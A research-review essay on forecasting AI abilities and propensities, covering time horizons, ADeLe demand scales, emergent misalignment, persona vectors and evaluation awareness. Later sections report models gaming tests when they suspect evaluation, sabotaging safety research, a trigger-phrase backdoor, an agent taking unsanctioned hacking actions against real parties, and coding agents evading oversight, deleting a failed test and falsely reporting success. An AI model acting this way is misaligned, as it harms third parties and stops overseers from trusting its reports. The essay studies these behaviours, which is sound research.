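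The 50 per cent horizon has grown very quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put it at about 50 minutes for the best models. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The 80 per cent horizon has grown at a similar rate, so models have become fairly reliable on much longer tasks, but the range of tasks with an uncertain outcome has grown in proportion.

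The horizon is still a poor guide to a single task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The curve gives all these tasks roughly even odds of success. Because GPT-5's results on most of them were the same on every run, a forecaster who knew more about the tasks could have done far better.

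The time a task takes people also predicts its difficulty for AI better at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that took people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. So a model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's scale.

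The figures for long tasks are especially rough. In January 2026 METR's tests included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the rest would take. According to a later analysis by METR (2026), correcting for errors in human times might lower the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

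A model may also pass a test without having done the job. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. Most of the tasks have results that a program can check, but the November update included some that need more judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Knowing how long a person would take to design such a test wouldn't have predicted this.

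### Matching a task's demands to a model's abilities

A task can take a long time because it involves difficult reasoning, needs obscure knowledge, or just has a lot to do. A model may be good at one of these and bad at another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the single measure of difficulty with 18 scales. The method is called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), and *Nature* published the work in 2026.

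Eleven of the scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information, and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge, from natural science to everyday life. The last two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books or online, where a model could have memorised it. Volume reflects how long the task would take a competent person. Putting ten easy sums in one question raises its volume but doesn't make the reasoning harder. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a random guess is wrong, which is 75 per cent for a question with four options.

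Each scale has a written rubric describing levels from 0 to 5 or above, with three example questions for each level. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for working with quantities. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) think of each level in terms of how many people it would take to have a 95 per cent chance that at least one answers correctly. It would take 1,000 people at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4.

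The researchers had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 instances from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. Five people also rated a sample and discussed their differences until they agreed. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

The researchers can use these ratings to measure each of a model's abilities separately. To draw a "characteristic curve" for knowledge of natural science, they take all the questions at each level of that scale, leave out any with a higher level on another scale, and plot how often the model succeeds. The model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, which was 4.3 for Llama-3.1-405B. That model got 62 per cent of the questions on this curve right. If the researchers had added hundreds of copies of the hardest questions, that score would have fallen below 40 per cent,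 but the ability would still have been 4.3. Unlike a factor from factor analysis, this measure of ability also doesn't depend on which other models are in the study.

Zhou and colleagues made such profiles for 15 models. Larger models had more knowledge, and models trained to reason at length were better at logic, quantities and identifying relevant information. Reasoning models were also better at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. In both model families where the researchers could compare sizes, the largest model was only slightly better than the second largest on nearly every scale.

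### A worked forecast

To show how profiles lead to predictions, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with four abilities at levels (1, 2, 4, 2) facing a question with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). They predict that it will fail because its second ability is two levels too low. Its spare ability on the other three scales doesn't make up for this, just as being good at arithmetic doesn't help someone who can't read the question.

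We can quantify this with the simplest of their formulas, which applies σ to the difference between each ability and the matching demand.

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Chance of coping with this demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| Third | 4 | 1 | +3 | 95% |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | +2 | 88% |

The forecast depends on how we combine these chances. A plain average gives 67 per cent, so the system would probably succeed. If it has to meet every demand and the chances are independent, we should multiply them, which gives 7 per cent. The researchers tried several kinds of average on real models, and the one that worked best gave low values more weight than a plain average does. This suggests that strengths only partly make up for weaknesses.

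### How good are the forecasts?

The more accurate forecasts come from an assessor, a separate model trained to predict whether a given AI system will answer a given question correctly. Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of the 15 systems, using the questions' demand levels and unguessability and whether the system had answered correctly. They tested each assessor on new questions from familiar tasks, on whole tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out.

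They compared it with two assessors that used the question's text. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned for the job. The supplement adds a much cruder method, in which GPT-4o rates each question's overall difficulty from 1 to 5. The table gives each method's AUC, where guessing would score 0.50 and a perfect ranking 1. The figures are averages weighted towards the more accurate systems.

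| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One rating of difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| System's average score | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Assessors that used the demand levels performed best on unfamiliar material. Their probabilities were also more accurate, off by about 4 percentage points on average on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama. Once GPT-4o has rated the questions, training one of these assessors takes about four seconds on a laptop, while each Llama assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

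However, the single rating of difficulty did nearly as well as the 18 scales on new benchmarks, achieving about four fifths of their improvement over chance. The case for using 18 scales instead of one is therefore much weaker on new material, where we most need forecasts, than on familiar tasks. The scales' advantage over the fine-tuned Llama also almost disappeared for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate system in the study (0.710 against 0.704). Zhou and colleagues think the forecasts got worse on new benchmarks mainly because those benchmarks had too few very hard questions and covered too few combinations of demands.

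Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, says in its summary *ADeLe* that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88 per cent accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which isn't the share of forecasts that were correct. That AUC was for new questions from familiar tasks; on new benchmarks it was 0.83.

Microsoft also says that GPT-5 did better than standard models on reasoning and on interpreting what users want, but the forecasts in the supplement are for the same 15 models. Since o1 already got 84 per cent of the questions right, current models would probably fail too few of them to train a good assessor. The researchers plan to extend the scales beyond level 5, which will also require harder questions.

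### Do human scales miss what matters to a machine?

The researchers drew their scales partly from studies of human and animal minds, and the levels refer to how many people could answer. Questions may be hard for machines for reasons that these scales don't cover. For example, GPT-4 decoded likely sentences much better than unlikely ones, but a rater who thinks about the steps involved will give both the same level of reasoning. The atypicality scale might capture some of the difference. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two wordings of the same question would usually get the same levels, even if a model answers only one correctly.

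Some individual results don't fit the scales either. GPT-4o and the human raters both rated a question about how to serve a lawsuit on a university level 5 for social knowledge, but GPT-4o answered it correctly. The supplement suggests that either the raters were wrong or something outside the scales affected the answer.

The main reply is that the scales predict well in practice. The comparison with the fine-tuned Llama is good evidence for this. Llama could use any pattern in the text, including ones that matter only to machines, but it predicted no better than the scales on familiar tasks and worse on new ones. If the scales miss important demands, fine-tuning Llama didn't capture them in a form that carried over to other tests.

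But good forecasts don't show that models have these 18 abilities. With only six of the measures, the AUC on new benchmarks was 0.74, almost the same as with all of them. Atypicality, volume and unguessability, which aren't meant to be abilities, reached 0.74 on familiar tasks by themselves. We also can't learn much about rare failures from an average. A model that failed one very easy question in a thousand would have almost the same AUC as one that failed none, but the difference could matter a great deal to a hospital. The scales are therefore more useful for estimating a model's chances of success than for ruling out strange mistakes.

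### Learning from one attempt

An assessor that works only from the text doesn't explain why it expects a failure. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know when to ask a person instead of the AI system. In an earlier study described in the supplement, a small language model learned to predict a larger one's mistakes and identified nearly half of them before the larger model ran.

If the system has already attempted the question, a forecaster can also use the reasoning from that attempt. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, trained a Behavior Forecaster, which starts as a copy of the target model. It reads one attempt and predicts either how often the target would give the same answer again or how much the target's answer would change if part of the question were missing. For training data, they ran the target ten times on each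 question and ten more times on each altered version.

They compared the forecaster with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which received the same reasoning but no special training. The table shows how closely each one's ranking of the cases matched the true ranking when the target was Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. A perfect match scores 1, and random guesses average 0.

| Forecaster | Would it repeat its answer? | Would removing a part change it? |
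|---|---|---|
| Behavior Forecaster | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The two much larger models probably did worse because a model's written reasoning often doesn't accurately describe how it reached its answer, as with Claude's explanation of its addition. The forecaster can learn which patterns in the reasoning tend to come before an unstable answer, so it doesn't have to assume the reasoning is accurate.

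In Levy and colleagues' results, removing the reasoning clearly worsened only one of the two kinds of forecast for OLMo-3-7B-Think, their main target, although they say it substantially worsened both. The forecaster's score for predicting whether OLMo would repeat its answer fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Its score for predicting the effect of removing part of the question fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, as long as the forecaster's input still repeated the question after the answer.

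The forecaster also needs training on similar material. When Levy and colleagues left each of their three datasets out of training in turn, the forecaster scored 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12 at predicting repeated answers on the missing dataset. After a little training on that dataset, its scores rose to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19.

None of these scores measures whether the answer is correct. A model can repeat the same mistake every time, as GPT-5 did on a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so a forecast that an answer is stable isn't a good reason to trust it. A forecast that the answer is unstable is still a good reason to check it.

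### Can a model predict its own success?

The easiest way to forecast success would be to ask the model. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate, before answering a question, the chance that they would answer it correctly. The estimates were useful on questions like those in the training set and carried over partly to other subjects, where they were less accurate.

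Later models still tend to be too confident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, the study that offered models programming contracts, found that all the models it tested overestimated their chances of success, although most were better than random guessing at telling likely successes from likely failures. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart. On tasks with many steps, several of the best models became more overconfident as they went along.

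A model might contain information about itself that an outsider can't easily observe. Felix Binder and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training two models on the same data to predict the first model's answers. The first model predicted its own answers better than the second did, but only on simple tasks.

Outside forecasters have usually predicted a model's success better than the model itself has. The ADeLe supplement cites an assessor that predicted results on more than 100 tasks more accurately than the models' own confidence did. When Levy and colleagues gave OLMo its own reasoning to read, it forecast much less accurately than the trained copy, and less accurately than GPT-5.4 and Claude. So without further training, a model may not be able to use what its reasoning shows about its later answers.

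### Why sudden abilities are hard to forecast

All these methods learn from a mixture of successes and failures, so they have little to learn from if no existing model can do the task. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed dozens of abilities, including some kinds of arithmetic, that seemed absent in smaller models and then appeared quite suddenly in larger ones. If every model so far has scored zero, extending the trend predicts that the next one will too.

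Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right, and it gets each one right with probability p. If its mistakes are independent, it will get the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
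|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test gives no credit for partly correct answers, a model that improves steadily on single tokens will score almost nothing for a long time, then improve rapidly. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly correct arithmetic, much of the sudden improvement became gradual. More than 92 per cent of the apparent jumps on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two scoring methods that give no credit for a near miss.

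This makes some abilities easier to forecast. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. It tracked the logarithm of the success rate, which shows an improvement from 0.1 to 1 per cent as clearly as one from 10 to 100. Ruan and colleagues' formula also predicted several abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly.

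But users often need the whole answer to be right. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, even if the model has improved on the other digits. To forecast when a model will become useful, we would still need to know how often it gets every part right at once. We can't simply multiply its success rates on the parts, because real mistakes aren't independent. Some jumps in performance also reflect a real change inside the network, as in grokking, and partial-credit scores may give no early warning of those.

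Multiple-choice questions are also hard to forecast because a model's choice depends on the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer and other colleagues described in 2024. Suppose three successive models assign probabilities of 20, 25 and 30 per cent to the right option, and 36, 32 and 28 per cent to the most probable wrong one. Both trends are smooth, but the first two models get the question wrong and the third gets it right. Someone who tracked only the right option wouldn't know when to expect the change. On a large test, such changes happen at different times for different questions, so the average score can rise smoothly even though the result on each question changes abruptly.

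## Can we predict how training will change what a system tends to do?

A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software can report it, fix it or use it to steal money. We might be able to forecast whether the model will find the flaw, but what it does next depends on its propensities. Its abilities and propensities come from the same training, but one can carry over to a new situation without the other.

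### The agent that ran past the coin

An early demonstration used the video game CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play the game and rewarded it only for reaching the coin. The training levels varied a great deal, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the network still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

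This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Under the formal definition, the system must earn little reward in the new situation, and its moves must be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following arbitrary rules. An agent that fell into the first pit would meet only the first condition.

During training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, so researchers couldn't tell from the reward which goal the network had learned. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to favour substitute goals that are simpler to learn or that bring more frequent rewards, but it can be hard to tell in advance which those are. In one of their mazes, a network trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned the colour and not the shape.

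Putting the coin in random places in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make an agent go for coins anywhere. Both remedies depend on someone realising that position might matter. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that corrected its goal by continuing to learn on the new levels without any rewards. In the same paper, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary trained agent got it about 59 per cent of the time. Better dodging could explain the whole difference, so an observer could easily mistake the original failure for partial success.

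Greater ability doesn't necessarily make a system behave better. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with two components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions will lead to fewer blunders, but if the second component gives high scores to the wrong results, they will also make the system more effective at bringing those results about.

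### Do abilities or goals carry over further?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that something like this will happen on a much larger scale. He expects that AI systems' abilities will at some point extend far beyond their training, to whole fields such as physics and bioengineering, but that their alignment (pursuing what the developers intended) will not. He calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

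Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because false beliefs hinder nearly all of them. Nothing comparable pulls a system's goals towards what people want, since a system can be excellent at physics whatever it uses physics for. Greater ability also works against the restrictions that training adds, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being shut down. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, which gave humans appetites for food and sex. People eventually understood this, but they didn't make leaving offspring their aim, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

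Beren Millidge argued the opposite in 2024, that alignment probably generalises further than capabilities. He reasoned that judging whether a result is good is usually easier than achieving it. Language models are also trained on an enormous amount of text about what people value before anyone trains them to act, so they should know what people would think of an unfamiliar plan well before they can carry it out. In 2023, Quintin Pope criticised the comparison with evolution. He argued that people advanced so suddenly because culture let each generation keep what the last one had learned. Nearly all of that learning had previously been lost, and he saw no similar loss for AI training to eliminate.

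Much of this disagreement is about whether a system that understands people's values will act on them. Soares expects models to answer moral questions well and doesn't count good answers as evidence either way. Millidge would have stronger evidence if models kept to their restrictions in unfamiliar work as they became more capable, even when breaking one would help them and they had no reason to think anyone was watching. If the restrictions held on ordinary tasks but repeatedly failed on harder ones that the models could still do well, that would support Soares.

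Soares says he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, but he can't specify those levels in advance. He admits that sceptics of his view will therefore probably remain sceptical until it is too late. Experiments on present models can't settle a dispute about much more capable ones, but they can show whether goals and restrictions generalise as researchers expect.

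### Insecure code

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported a result that few people had expected. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended violence, and others proposed that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

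The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They had picked those eight questions partly because the answers were striking. On a larger set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. To find the cause, they also trained models on other versions of the data.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no explanation | about 20% |
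| Secure code | close to 0 |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | close to 0 |
| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears | about 50% with the phrase, under 0.1% without it |

The security-class version is the most informative, because the assistant's code was the same and only the user's request was different. So the flaws alone weren't enough to cause the change. In the trigger version, a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem almost entirely. Another model, trained to comply with harmful requests, complied with them much more often but was far less likely to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment therefore isn't just the loss of a model's training to refuse.

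Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a long list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the hostility to humans and the admiration for Hitler.

### Bird names, owls and bad medical advice

Later teams found the same effect with other kinds of data. In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports, and up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. Another team trained GPT-4.1 on harmless cheating, such as stuffing an essay with words that an automatic grader rewarded, and the model began to describe fantasies of ruling as a dictator.

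Training can also generalise in directions other than evil. In December 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds using obsolete names from a nineteenth-century book. The model then often answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and it cited the telegraph as a recent invention. In a second experiment, they trained a model on 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, each harmless on its own, that together fitted Hitler. The model also adopted Hitler's views, which were not in the data.

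Someone who read the data carefully might at least have guessed what would happen in these cases, but not in an experiment by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues in July 2025. They told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy of the same model on the lists. The copy named owls as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The effect generally disappeared when the second model was of a different type, so the lists don't seem to contain a message about owls that any reader could find. The researchers also proved a limited version of the result. If two networks start from the same weights and the second is trained to imitate the first on any data, a small enough training step will not move the second further from the first overall.

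### Training as a choice of character

During pretraining, a language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including nurses, fraudsters and film villains. One explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write as characters it can already represent, rather than creating new behaviour. The characters that become more likely are those who would plausibly have produced the training examples. For example, someone who slips flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious, unless the code is for a security class, in which case the writer is probably a helpful teacher. This is the same reasoning as in the number game, with characters in place of rules.

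OpenAI researchers found evidence for this inside GPT-4o in June 2025. They split the network's activity into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one kind of content, and compared them before and after training on bad advice. The feature that best controlled misalignment had been most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct reversed most of the misalignment, even when the examples came from a different subject. Earlier work with influence functions had suggested something similar by tracing an assistant's stated wish to avoid shutdown to a story about the computer Hal.

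In mid-2025, Anthropic researchers published a measurement based on this idea, which they call a persona vector. To get the vector for "evil", they instructed a model to answer some questions maliciously and others kindly, then subtracted its average internal activity during the kind answers from its average during the malicious ones. The difference gives a direction in the network's internal activity. After the researchers fine-tuned two small open models on various datasets, how far each model had moved in this direction correlated closely with how malicious its answers had become. Vectors for flattery and for making things up gave similar results, and the correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97.

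### Has the explanation predicted anything?

An explanation that fits cases as different as nineteenth-century bird names and admiration for Hitler might fit any case. It is useful for prediction only if we can use it to work out, before training, how a dataset will change a system's behaviour.

Persona vectors have been used to predict how fine-tuning will change a model's traits. For each dataset, the Anthropic team measured how much further its answers lay in the "evil" direction than the answers the model would have given on its own. This difference, which they could calculate before any fine-tuning, predicted fairly well how malicious the model would become. The team also used it to find some harmful examples that an AI filter had missed. However, researchers have to choose which traits to measure. Someone who measured evil, flattery and fabrication would have had no warning that training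 on bird names would make a model respond as if it were in the nineteenth century.

The explanation also implies that bad behaviour in the training examples should affect the model's wider behaviour less if the prompt gives another reason for it, because it is then weaker evidence of a bad character. Anthropic tested this in November 2025 on a model that had learned to cheat in real programming tasks, for example by making a program exit early so that its tests appeared to pass. As it learned to cheat, the model also became more deceptive in general, and it sabotaged safety research in 12 per cent of attempts. When the researchers added a line to the training prompt saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model cheated just as much, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Another team had found in October that if the instructions called a model malicious while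 it was trained on insecure code, the model behaved much better once the team removed those instructions.

These are real successes, because telling a model that it may cheat sounds like bad advice, yet it worked. But the security-class control was already evidence that it would, and the result can be explained without characters. If the prompt already makes the bad behaviour likely, training changes the weights less, and that alone could limit the effect on other prompts.

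Soligo, Turner and colleagues have a more general explanation, based on the networks' inductive bias. They trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but had to penalise it for changing anywhere else. The general solution, being bad at everything, fitted the training data better for the same amount of change in the weights, and it held up better under random disturbances. A network biased towards simple, stable rules would therefore tend to find it first. This is compatible with the persona explanation, since a ready-made character may make the general solution easier to reach. Neither explanation predicted the rates of misalignment, and nobody worked out in advance that training on insecure code would produce 20 per cent misaligned answers in GPT-4o and far fewer in an open Qwen model.

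### How do you measure a tendency?

Extra ability rarely makes a model less likely to succeed, but too much caution can do as much harm as too little. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each question an "ideal band" for a propensity, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. The chance of success is

P = A σ(a(θ − l)) σ(a(u − θ))

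where θ is the model's propensity, a is how sharply success falls at the edges, and A scales the result so that it reaches 100 per cent in the middle of the band. If u is infinite, the formula becomes the ordinary one for abilities.

One of their questions offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50 per cent chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500 dollars. The average payouts are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the second option is best. On a scale of risk aversion where 0 is neutral, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With the basic sharpness set to 1, a model at −1 is certain to succeed. The chance of success falls to about 90 per cent at 0, 54 per cent at 1 and 4 per cent at 3, where the model is too risk-averse to take the bet.

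The researchers wrote about 250 easy questions for each of four propensities, so that mistakes would reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. The propensities were preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. GPT-4.1 estimated the band for each question, and the researchers then found the θ that made a model's actual answers most probable. When they instructed twelve models to lean one way or the other, the measured propensity usually changed to match the instructions, but there were exceptions, such as a Nemotron model whose measured introversion hardly changed.

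They also tested whether propensities improve forecasts of success, by taking assessors that used the 18 demand scales from ADeLe and adding ratings of how far each question drew on three of the propensities. The added ratings made no significant difference for new questions from familiar benchmarks. For whole benchmarks the assessors had never seen, the ratings raised the average AUC by 0.019, and the forecasts improved for 10 of the 12 models (p = 0.007).

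That is a small gain where forecasts are weakest. It doesn't establish much about conduct, because the assessors were still predicting whether answers would be correct. The extra ratings also describe the questions, so they may help by capturing a kind of difficulty that the 18 scales miss. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and when dealing with people, but they haven't tested this yet. They changed the models' tendencies with instructions rather than training, so their scales could measure an effect like emergent misalignment but haven't been used to predict one.

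### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

Some behaviour matters even if it almost never happens. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of giving dangerous instructions each time someone asks, the chance that it will do so at least once in a million requests is about 63 per cent. A test with 1,000 requests would almost certainly miss this behaviour.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test request by estimating how likely it is to produce the behaviour, even if the model refuses when they try it. They call this the request's elicitation probability, p. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest values, so the method forecasts how high p will get as the number of requests grows:

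1. Estimate p for every request in the test.
2. Convert each estimate to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates them to the logarithm of how rare such scores are.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in real use.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. The table applies the line to an invented case in which the first two rows are test results and the others are forecasts.

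| Number of requests | Likely elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

Jones and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which used the average request instead of the extreme ones, was too low 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they would falsely reassure a developer. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than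 a factor of ten.

A forecast that depends on ten requests will vary with which requests happen to be sampled. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same population as the real ones. It can extend test results to a larger number of similar requests, but it can't correct for people who ask in new ways, or for a model that behaves differently in tests.

### When the model suspects a test

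The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests many leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes how several properties that people rely on to oversee these systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models.

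A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it otherwise would. Anthropic's analysis linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

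In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) tested whether models cheat less when one added line identifies the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. In a programming task designed to tempt models to cheat, Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut 34 per cent of the time without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

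We can use these rates to work out how the 96 per cent figure would affect a test's accuracy. Suppose a model cheats 7 per cent of the time when it suspects a test and 34 per cent when it doesn't. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of test runs, it will cheat in about 8 per cent of them. If it is equally suspicious in real use, it will cheat at the same rate there, and the test will have been accurate. But if it suspects a test in only 10 per cent of real tasks, it will cheat in about 31 per cent of them. We would therefore also need to know how often the model suspects a test in real use, and that figure is missing.

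Running the test more times would help only slowly. Out of 1,000 runs, about 40 would show how the model behaves when it isn't suspicious. If it behaved well in all 40, we could be 95 per cent confident only that it misbehaves less than about 7 per cent of the time when it isn't suspicious. This assumes that the 40 runs are typical and that the model suspects a test only if it mentions one.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, so evaluators can't simply assume that models behave worse in real use and add a safety margin. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for improved its results substantially, and giving it a false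 purpose made them worse. The models may have failed partly because they guessed the purpose wrongly.

A model can also be wrong when it suspects that something is part of a test. In July 2026 UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network while it had access to the real internet. In nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

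This is some evidence against Millidge's argument, because the model could judge the action correctly and still took it. The case resembles that of the agent that ran past the coin, although this model is far more skilled and nobody has shown which goal it had learned. In another hacking test, which UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's own infrastructure.

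Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model calls the situation a simulation in its reasoning. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a simulation, because the suspicion may have caused it.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by studying real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real sessions with AI coding agents. About 2 per cent included severe cases of evading oversight, and about 2 per cent included severe cases of misrepresenting success. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. These rates reflect real use, but researchers can measure them only after people have started using the system, and they include only detectable misconduct. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence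 & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make such detection possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.
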